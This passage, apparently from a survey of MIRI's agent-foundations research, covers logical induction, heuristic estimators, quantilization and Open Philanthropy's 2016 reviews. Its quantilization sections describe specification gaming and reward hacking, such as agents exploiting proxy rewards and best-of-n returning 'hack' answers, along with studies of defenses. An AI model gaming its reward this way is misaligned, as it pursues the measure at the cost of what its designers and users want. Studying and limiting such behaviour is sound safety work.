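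The paper is still clearly an outside extension. Both authors work at the University of Warwick, and they reuse polynomial-time traders with limited budgets and the argument that if all the traders combined cannot exploit the market, no single trader can. They also simplify the pricing. A trader's order for one statement depends only on that statement's price and never increases as the price rises, so the market can find each price separately, without searching for a fixed point of all prices at once.

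Most works that mention logical induction do not extend it. Levine, for example, explains the criterion in one paragraph of his 2026 survey and suggests that a program could use it to estimate, before finding a proof, whether its opponent will cooperate. He proves nothing with it, and that part of the survey ends with an open problem about Löb's theorem.

### Philosophers on logical omniscience

In philosophy, the problem of logical omniscience is the demand for certainty about every logical truth. In 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues presented logical induction as an approach to it, but some philosophers have since worked on the problem without mentioning their result.

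A common response is that only an ideally rational person has to be logically omniscient. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) argues that this is indefensible on any interpretation of "ideally rational". In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) defends a version of the requirement for agents with unlimited computing power and memory, but not for people.

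Pettigrew's example is a student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to check the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. It is a logical truth, but the student could reasonably start out uncertain and become more confident with each of the four rows. If the student gives it a probability of 75 percent and sells a share in it for 75 cents, the buyer is certain to gain 25 cents. According to the usual Dutch book argument, this makes the student irrational.

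Following a 1967 paper by Ian Hacking, Pettigrew replies that a loss has to be certain from the student's own point of view. A world is "personally possible" for someone if nothing they have experienced or worked out rules it out. Before completing the table, the student hasn't ruled out worlds in which the formula is false, and in those worlds the buyer loses 75 cents. To determine when the student ought to think further, Pettigrew uses I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. It follows that people should work out a logical fact if the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Hardly anyone has an excuse for doubting "if neither A nor B is true, then A is not true", because checking it takes almost no effort.

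The plausible worlds of logical induction play a similar role, since they too are the worlds that reasoning has not yet excluded. Pettigrew's theory can tell a person when to stop thinking, which a logical inductor can't do. But it also allows someone who knows only that an uncomputed digit of π is one of the ten digits to give 40 percent probability to the claim that it is a 7, because this is consistent with what they have ruled out. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake over a long series of such digits. Pettigrew also leaves open how people rule out worlds, while in logical induction the deductive process rules them out.

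### Is a guarantee about the long run enough?

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, asked how close a program can come to assigning coherent probabilities to statements of arithmetic. They started with Gaifman's condition, which a logical inductor can't meet. In their version, the probability of "some number has F" must equal the limit of the probabilities of "one of the first n numbers has F". They proved that a coherent assignment that meets this condition gives probability 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

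The proof adds one "some" or "every" at a time. Peano Arithmetic proves every true statement that some calculation gives a certain result, so the assignment is right about these. Suppose it is right about every statement of the form "n has F". If some number has F, at least one of these statements has probability 1, and so does "some number has F". If no number has F, the probability that one of the first n numbers has it is always 0, and so is the limit, which is the probability of "some number has F". Probabilities for "every" follow by negation. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define which statements of arithmetic are true, so no program can calculate such an assignment or even approach it in the limit.

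Without Gaifman's condition, a program can approach a coherent assignment. It can go through all statements in order, accepting each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the statements accepted so far, in which case it accepts the negation. Confirming that no contradiction exists takes infinitely long, so the program may have to revise earlier decisions. Accepted statements get probability 1, and averaging several such assignments gives probabilities between 0 and 1. Mercier and colleagues proved that nothing much better is possible, because no program can even approach a coherent assignment through a series of lower bounds.

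They were not satisfied with probabilities that a program can only approach, because nobody can tell how close the program is at any given time, and for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". They rejected the comparison with statistics, where many methods also have guarantees only for very large samples, because statisticians usually know how quickly those methods converge. They did not have logical induction in mind, but their objection is probably the strongest one to it as a theory of rational belief. The logical induction criterion allows any prices on a particular day, so a mathematician can't use it to judge whether 40 percent is a reasonable probability for a particular conjecture today.

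One reply is that no theory can do what the objection demands, since every computable method that ends up certain of exactly the provable statements, including logical induction, lacks a computable deadline. The other reply is that a logical inductor also anticipates theorems before they are proved, which makes it considerably better than the method that accepts statements one by one. But this doesn't answer the mathematician's question, because it too holds only in the long run.

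Mercier and colleagues concluded that they were still unsure how to define a computable probability function that "learns *logically*". Logical induction is a candidate for such a function. Its prices are computable every day because they need not be exactly coherent on any particular day. Their paper appeared ten years after logical induction and does not mention or cite it.

### Changing one's mind without new evidence

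Abram Demski used logical induction to question the standard account of learning. In Bayesian updating, someone who observes E becomes certain of E and changes the probability of every other statement to its previous conditional probability given E. Probabilities can't change in any other way. A logical inductor constantly breaks this rule, because its probabilities change as it computes, even if it has observed nothing new about the world.

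The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had rejected the rule for a different reason. Someone who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight may become 70 percent confident that it is green, without becoming certain of anything. Suppose they previously thought green and blue equally likely, and believed that 90 percent of the green cloth and 20 percent of the blue cloth in the shop was silk. Their probability that this piece is silk should rise from 55 percent to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 percent. Jeffrey later went further, allowing changes of opinion that follow no fixed rule, a view called radical probabilism. In a talk, Demski described radical probabilism as "more or less the same insight" as logical induction. The essay *Radical Probabilism* notes that Jeffrey still required opinions to obey the laws of probability at each moment, while a logical inductor follows them only approximately.

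Even without the Bayesian rule, not every change of opinion is reasonable. A logical inductor's changes of opinion have to be hard to predict in the long run, because traders would exploit price changes that they could repeatedly predict.

The market also affects how new theories get credit. In the nineteenth century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the difference. The Bayesian account has trouble explaining why this supported the theory, since everyone was already certain of the observation. Logical induction helps in one respect, because a logical inductor can learn the logical fact that the theory implies the shift. But a trader that bets on the new theory's predictions can profit only from what the market doesn't yet know. Scientists often value a theory for explaining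 what they already know, but the trader earns nothing from the shift itself, because shares in a known fact already cost $1.

### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often estimate quantities that they can't calculate. Suppose they want the number of primes between eᴺ and eᴺ + 1000N, where N is one billion. About one in a billion numbers of this size is prime, and the range contains 1,000 billion numbers, so there should be about 1,000 primes. This argument is convincing but isn't a proof. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a general theory of such arguments in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Paul Christiano had also worked on FairBot and reflective oracles.

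A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). It does not look for arguments, just as a proof checker does not look for proofs. For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Without any information about these digits, G should estimate 4.5 for each and 90 in total. Given a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, G should raise its estimate to 90.5. Given another proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4, it should return to 90. Once G has proofs for all twenty digits, it should give the correct answer, 78.

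Christiano and colleagues listed several properties that G should have. If an argument proves that Y is at least 0, for instance, the estimate should not be negative. G should also treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them. The paper's main subject is the principle that G should not be able to predict its own errors. One version requires that, if Π′ is part of Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

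In the example, before G sees any proof, it should expect its estimate after seeing the first one to be 90. If it expected 92, its current estimate should already be 92. Similarly, a logical inductor's current probabilities reflect its forecasts of its later ones.

An estimator could satisfy this equation by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case, even if it estimated badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring that, over some known range of problems, G's errors average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. One of their test problems was to estimate the average product of several quantities that follow correlated bell curves. They proved that computing a linear estimator of this kind for that problem is #P-hard, even with a small set of predictors. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic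 puzzle. They left open whether approximate versions are feasible in general.

Christiano and colleagues contrast their deductive approach with logical induction's inductive one. A heuristic estimator derives its answer from the arguments it receives, while a logical inductor weights traders in proportion to their past performance. The difference matters most for a single unfamiliar question, because a logical inductor's guarantee is only meaningful over a long series of similar questions. A heuristic estimator should give a sensible answer to one question and, unlike a logical inductor, show which arguments that answer depends on. Christiano and colleagues hope that heuristic estimators will help explain the behaviour of neural networks.

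Heuristic estimators are therefore more a rival to logical induction than a successor. They share its subject and one of the properties it satisfies, but they do not use its market or its theorems. Logical induction's main achievement is that Garrabrant and colleagues stated a criterion and proved that an algorithm meets it. Christiano and colleagues were still looking for the right criterion in 2024 and had no general algorithm.

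## Quantilization and later methods that limit optimization

Quantilization concerns how hard an agent should try to achieve its goal, whereas the results described so far concern what an agent should believe and how it should deal with its equals. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed it in the 2016 workshop paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. It belongs to the agenda's work on error-tolerant designs because Taylor meant it for agents whose utility function leaves out things that matter.

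### How a good measure can pick bad actions

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give an AI system a proxy, a measure that usually correlates with what they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists cases where this went wrong. A system trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve a fast walk grew large legs and fell over.

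This can happen even if the proxy is nearly always accurate. A proxy's score for an action is the action's true value plus an error. An agent that looks for the highest score will tend to find an action with a large positive error, and the more actions it searches, the larger that error is likely to be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

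### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A quantilizer uses a utility function, a fraction q and a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, which together have probability q under γ. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. If q is 1, it samples from γ. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions with nonzero probability under γ.

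Within the top fraction, the quantilizer divides each action's probability γ(a) by q so that the total is 1. It gives all other actions probability 0. So the probability Q(a) that it takes action a is at most γ(a)/q for every action.

Taylor's guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. This cost is never negative. If its average under γ is at most C, the quantilizer's expected cost is

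Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) ≤ C/q.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent therefore has at most 10 times the expected harm of γ, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of 1,000 trading strategies, all equally likely under γ. The first earns $1,000, the second $2,000, and so on up to $1 million. The most profitable strategy also sets off a market crash that costs other people $10 million, a loss that the utility function doesn't include.

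| Agent | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected hidden cost | Profit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates γ | $500,500 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $490,500 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | $950,500 | 1% | $100,000 | $850,500 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | $995,500 | 10% | $1,000,000 | −$4,500 |
| Maximizer | $1,000,000 | 100% | $10,000,000 | −$9,000,000 |

This is the worst case, since the harmful strategy is at the top of the ranking. Going from the top 10 percent to the top 1 percent adds only $45,000 in profit but makes a crash ten times as likely.

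### Why no other rule does better

Suppose designers want an agent whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ, whatever the hidden costs are. The agent then can't give any action a a probability above γ(a)/q, because its expected cost would be too high if that action were the only harmful one. Under this cap, the agent maximizes expected utility by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does exactly this, so no rule with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. The argument assumes the designers know nothing about the costs. If they know that a particular action is harmful, they can do better by ruling it out.

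An older idea for limiting optimization is satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. MIRI pointed out that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer is much less likely to do so if building a maximizer has a very low probability under γ. If that probability is one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 builds a maximizer with probability at most one in 100,000 in each decision.

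### Where the guarantee stops helping

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution, γ. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of agent foundations, compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple. The heap corresponds to γ, which someone has to supply. If γ comes from a model of human behaviour that assigns too high a probability to some harmful actions, quantilizing can multiply that probability by up to 1/q.

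The cap also applies to good actions. If one human attempt in a million solves a certain problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer that solves it reliably needs a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows an expected cost up to a million times that of γ.

Taylor also showed that quantilizers can behave badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half the actions under γ do $1,000 of hidden good and the other half do $1,000 of hidden harm, so the average effect is zero. The top 10 percent by expected utility might all come from the harmful half, and the quantilizer would then do $1,000 of harm every time. The guarantee permits this because it counts only the harm, which averages $500 under γ, and allows up to ten times that, or $5,000.

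Repeated decisions are another problem, because the factors multiply. Suppose an agent twice names a number between 0 and 1, its utility is the sum, and γ makes all numbers equally likely. If it quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/8, both numbers will be above 0.875. Under γ this happens one time in 64, so the expected cost can be 64 times that of γ. After ten such choices the factor is 8¹⁰, or more than a billion. The agent can keep the factor at 8 by treating the two numbers as a single decision and picking from the top eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. But to do this in general, an agent has to compare plans for everything it will ever do.

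The factor also stays at 8 if the harms from separate choices add up, though this isn't always a safe assumption. In Taylor's example, an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the two are equally likely under γ. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. No single choice is more than twice as likely as under γ, but the system could still choose a sequence that forms a dangerous program.

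### Extensions to sequences of decisions

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues directly extended quantilization to agents that act over many steps and may observe false rewards. Their agent needs a threshold as an input, and they left open whether it could find a suitable one while running. They thanked Taylor, who invented quantilization, for comments on it.

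Kosoy, who had also extended logical induction, worked out a more general theory for an agent that moves among a finite number of states. In each state, the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. Every state has a known reward and may also have an unknown penalty, and penalties add up over time. The trusted distribution becomes a trusted policy σ, whose average penalty is at most η. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let Z_σ(s) be the same for the trusted policy. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

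expected reward − η · max Z(s)/Z_σ(s),

where the maximum is over all states. Kosoy called such a policy "quantilal".

The second term is the worst possible average penalty. For example, if η is 0.5, the trusted policy may have an average penalty of 0.5 that comes entirely from a state where it spends 1 percent of its time. A policy that spends 20 percent of its time there has 20 times the average penalty, or 0.5 × 20 = 10. It is worth adopting only if its expected reward is at least 9.5 higher than that of the trusted policy, whose average penalty is 0.5.

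A quantilal policy generally isn't a random choice from some top fraction, because the agent can't visit states in whatever proportions it likes. But if later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, just as some optimal policy does. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so limiting optimization in this setting is not fundamentally harder than optimizing.

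The theory avoids multiplying factors by assuming that penalties are attached to individual states. This assumption fails in the share-trading example, where the harm comes from the whole sequence of trades. A state could record the entire sequence, but there would be 2^1,000,000 such states after a million trades. The agent also has to know in advance how its actions affect the next state.

Another paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), cites Taylor and Carey and rewrites the definition of a quantilizer as a single formula. When several actions tie at the edge of the top fraction, the formula divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ, whereas Taylor broke ties arbitrarily. The paper then analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, for a tendency to seek power.

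### When is quantilizing the best choice?

Carey compared quantilizing with imitating people and with maximizing the proxy. In his framework, true performance is the proxy reward plus a hidden reward. People demonstrate the task, and the hidden reward of their actions averages at least −k. The strategy with the best guaranteed performance depends on what else one can assume about the hidden reward:

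| Hidden reward of an action | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantilizing |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Imitating or maximizing, depending on the numbers |
| Has no limits | Imitating |

Taylor's original setting is the first case, with an upper limit of zero on hidden benefits. Without an upper limit, quantilizing loses its advantage, because a few demonstrated actions might have enormous hidden benefits that make up for losses everywhere else. A quantilizer that takes these actions less often than people do may get only the losses. If the losses are limited, a maximizer risks no more than a quantilizer and gets a higher proxy reward.

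Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot should hop forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

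Carey used 901 human demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper, and 380 from an existing dataset for Video Pinball. He trained some neural networks to imitate all the demonstrations, trained others as quantilizers by having them imitate only the demonstrations with the best proxy scores, and trained other agents to maximize the proxy. The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the hidden reward is never positive, so the theory didn't predict that quantilization would work best in Hopper.

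In a February 2019 forum post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far but noted that it had received little attention. Quantilization can help with a real task only if doing slightly better than people is enough and everything important appears in either the utility function or the demonstrations. The system must also not cut back on actions with large unseen benefits, and better actions must score far enough above ordinary ones to justify departing from imitation. Carey thought it was still unclear whether any important task meets these conditions.

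Carey also found that Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch had independently rediscovered the method in 2017. They used it to plan with a learned model of the world, with the model's predicted performance as the proxy, but did not analyse in much detail why it worked.

### Choosing the best of n answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so it provides a natural trusted distribution. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from this reference model, scores them with a proxy (a reward model trained on human preferences), and returns the one with the highest score.

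The program returns one of the n samples, so the chance that it returns answer a is at most the chance that a is among them, which is at most n·γ(a). This is the quantilizer's cap with n in place of 1/q. By the same calculation as before, the expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the reference model.

A quantilizer with the same cap selects more strongly than best-of-n. With n = 10, the answer from best-of-n scores higher on average than 90.9 percent of the reference model's answers, compared with 95 percent for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. This is because best-of-n raises an answer's probability by the full amount the cap allows only at the top of the ranking. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derived the exact distribution of best-of-n answers. If no scores tie, an answer that beats a fraction u of the others becomes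 about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. With n = 10, the best answer becomes ten times as likely, but one at the 90th percentile becomes only 3.9 times as likely.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example that makes it possible to compare the two methods directly. A model can give three answers:

| Answer | Probability | Reward model's score | True acceptability |
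|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but prefers the hack to both. These are the resulting average acceptabilities:

| n | Best of n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.880 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.400 |

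Both methods help at first and then do harm. The quantilizer peaks earlier and higher, but at q = 0.01 it always returns the hack, because the hack makes up 2 percent of the trusted distribution. Quantilization protects against a hack only if q is much larger than the hack's share of that distribution.

More samples also bring diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. Even if a perfect judge picks the best of n answers, the average gain is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this limit only from 3.0 to 4.3, but raises the cap on harm a hundredfold.

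Nisan Stiennon, Paul Christiano and others made early use of best-of-n, which picks the best of several samples, in a 2020 paper on summarizing text. Stiennon and Christiano both had links to the work on FairBot, but the idea is too obvious for those links to be evidence that it came from quantilization.

### A quantilizer under another name

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposed a variant of best-of-n that draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks one of the best 100. As N grows, this approaches a random choice from the reference model's top 1/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

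Sriraman and Block, of Columbia University, presented the algorithm as new. They penalized a policy for any probability it assigns above M times the reference model's, and proved that the best policy under this penalty is to sample from the top 1/M. The penalty uses a measure from research on approximate sampling. They didn't mention quantilizers, so this seems to be a second rediscovery.

Taylor assumed a limit on the average hidden cost. Sriraman and Block instead assumed that the reward model misjudges only a fraction ε of random pairs of answers, which researchers can measure. They measured success by how often the returned answer is truly better than a random one from the reference model. The loss from a faulty reward model is then at most proportional to Mε, however many answers the program draws. For ordinary best-of-n, the corresponding limit grows with the number of answers drawn.

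They also proved that, in general, no method can guarantee much better results than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The advantage of their variant is that drawing too many samples does no harm, although someone still has to choose M. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual method where this advantage doesn't matter.

### Penalties on divergence

Developers can also train the model itself to get higher rewards. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), several common techniques maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

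KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/γ(a)),

where π is the new model and γ is the reference model.

Penalizing KL divergence is closely related to best-of-n sampling. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that the two methods give nearly the same distribution for long outputs if the model meets certain assumptions and n grows exponentially with the output's length. Khalaf and colleagues found an even closer match by making the number of samples random. At the same expected proxy reward, the KL divergences of their method and the best KL-penalized policy differ by at most 0.007.

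But the KL penalty offers much weaker protection than a quantilizer's cap, because it limits an average of logarithms, not the ratio for each answer. Suppose the reference model gives one kind of disastrous answer one time in a million, and the new model gives it one time in a hundred but otherwise behaves as before. The table compares this change with two mild forms of selection. It also includes the χ² divergence, the average of (π(a)/γ(a) − 1)² under the reference model.

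| | Largest increase in any answer's probability | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster rises to 1% | 10,000 times | 0.08 | 100 |
| Best of 2 | 2 times | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 2 times | 0.69 | 1 |

Making the disaster 10,000 times as likely is a smaller change, measured by KL divergence, than picking the better of two answers. If the reward model mistakenly gives the disaster a score of 1,000, the new model gains about 10 points of expected reward with almost no penalty. Under the reference model, the same mistake adds only 0.001 to the average score, which few people would notice. Errors are called heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter. Khalaf and colleagues report that Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that models trained with a KL penalty can still exploit a reward model with heavy-tailed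 errors.

The χ² divergence detects the change easily. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, who defined reward hacking in terms of the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, used the divergence as a penalty in training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used it to select among samples, and showed that this method is optimal for maximizing expected true reward while best-of-n is not. However, Block later noted with Sriraman that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better in practice or needed fewer samples.

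### Reward hacking in experiments

Khalaf and colleagues, at Harvard, studied how the true reward changes as a program selects harder on the proxy. They proved that for best-of-n and some related methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or turns only once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting where the expected true reward peaks. It requires true scores for a sample of answers, which might come from a more expensive judge.

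One experiment compared best-of-n with a softer rule, which picks one of the n samples at random but favours high scores, so the cap of n applies to it too. The experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, generated with the small language model Pythia-1.4B. The proxy equalled the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When these were the top 5 percent of answers, the softer rule, once tuned, got about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples upwards.

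In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as a stand-in for true preferences. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels, in some cases after corrupting 25 percent of them, and used each model to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and the tuned methods stopped near the peak. When a small model's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's from the start, sampling from the reference model without any selection worked best.

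The HedgeTune paper's review of earlier remedies covers ensembles of reward models, regularization, rejection sampling and pessimistic estimates, but not quantilization. HedgeTune adjusts selection based on errors that show up in a sample, so a disaster too rare to appear there won't affect the adjustment. A quantilizer's guarantee covers such a disaster too, but only limits its expected harm to a multiple of what it would be under the trusted distribution.

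Work from 2026 has focused on these rare, high-scoring answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that researchers usually grade reward models by their accuracy on typical answers, while best-of-n increasingly returns answers from a tiny top fraction. The reward model's behaviour in that fraction determines whether hacking is possible, and the overall correlation affects only where it begins. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also analyses extreme scores, to predict when more samples help. Its selection method beat best-of-n on datasets where hacking occurred and needed less computation.

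Adding a safety filter does not necessarily help. In an example from *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), a model gives an unsafe answer with a small probability ε, the filter wrongly passes it, and the reward model scores it highest. Best-of-n then returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the samples. With ε at 0.1 percent and 5,000 samples, this happens 99.3 percent of the time, although the filter classifies 99.9 percent of the model's answers correctly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would return the unsafe answer 1 percent of the time.

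### Is the loss of performance acceptable?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, cites 2016 work by Taylor and colleagues for the intuition that finding a reward hack takes more optimization than finding the desired behaviour. But the report says limiting optimization is unlikely to be a safeguard worth using, because it would restrict all of an agent's planning and make the agent perform significantly worse.

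*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to accept some loss. Unless a proxy objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it does worse than the status quo. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can use the same proxy to improve on the status quo. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), which cites Taylor, has an agent aim for target values on several criteria instead of maximizing.

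Limiting optimization reduces performance more on some tasks than on others. If a language model gives a good answer one time in ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can find one reliably while making any disaster at most ten times as likely. If the model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with a similarly strict limit can't solve it reliably. DeepMind's objection is therefore strongest for tasks where people want AI systems to do far better than the examples they learned from.

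## How outside experts judged the work in 2016 and 2017

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It found MIRI's research unusually hard to assess, so it commissioned detailed reviews from experts and published many of them anonymously, along with the reasons for its decision.

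### Which results the reviewers saw

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months: *Inductive Coherence*; the paper on learning with unbounded delays; logical induction; an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on approximation algorithms; and a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two of these outside reviewers read each written paper, except for the theorem-proving one, for which it was hard to find even one person with the right background. (That accounts for seven of the eight.)

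MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. MIRI did present it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, and both wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

Open Philanthropy asked for the selection to favour newer staff because it wanted to know whether another new researcher would be worth paying for. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped write. The five papers did not include those on FairBot and reflective oracles, which he coauthored, or the one on quantilization. MIRI had also offered the paper on the grain of truth problem, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other criteria.

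### What they thought

According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It also summarized its advisors' impression by saying that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would be substantially faster. The comparison covers only the submitted results, not everything MIRI had written in that time.

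The theorem-proving paper was the main exception. It deals with a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking proofs about that version, and each new version does the same with the next. Because of Gödel's theorem, a formal system cannot prove that it is itself reliable, but it can prove that a slightly weaker system is. Fallenstein and Kumar varied a system's strength by changing how many sets of a certain enormous size it assumes exist. A system that assumes n + 1 of these sets can prove that a system assuming only n is reliable, so a program that starts by assuming enough of them can approve any chosen number of upgrades in a row. They implemented the method in HOL, an existing logic for computer-checked proofs.

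In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that the paper contained no worked example of a self-updating program, and apparently no proof checker running inside HOL, which such a program would need. One advisor thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", mostly because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. The other advisor rated it about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

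Neither outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was enthusiastic. One of the paper's three conditions concerns sequences in which each statement implies the next, and one reviewer asked why anyone should care about them. This reviewer also pointed out that the algorithm's running time is double-exponential. If it takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, stage 10 needs more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. The reviewer also suspected that no program could determine how close an early probability is to its final value.

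An advisor added that the definition lets a system be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct this with more computing time. Safety depends on what a system does in the time it has. This objection and the one about early probabilities apply equally to logical induction, which guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

The paper on unbounded delays fared worst. One reviewer found problems in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depends. The algorithm compares two forecasters on a series of predictions of random length, so knowing that the series continues might reveal something about results that the proof treats as still unknown. The reviewer thought the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort, but found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when studying a question that arises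 from a lack of it.

The second reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The first estimated a couple of weeks for a postdoc or junior professor who already knew the field, and another month or two to write a correct proof. The second also knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, while the first named one from 2013 whose main theorem allows them.

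Open Philanthropy also asked its advisors whether the agenda mattered for safety. They generally did not think that solving the agenda's research problems would be crucial, and they agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Of the four advisors, Christiano had thought about these questions longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 for one year. Its reasons for making the smaller grant included MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review, and doubts about its own verdict.

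### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews, Soares estimated the chances that outside reviewers would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good:

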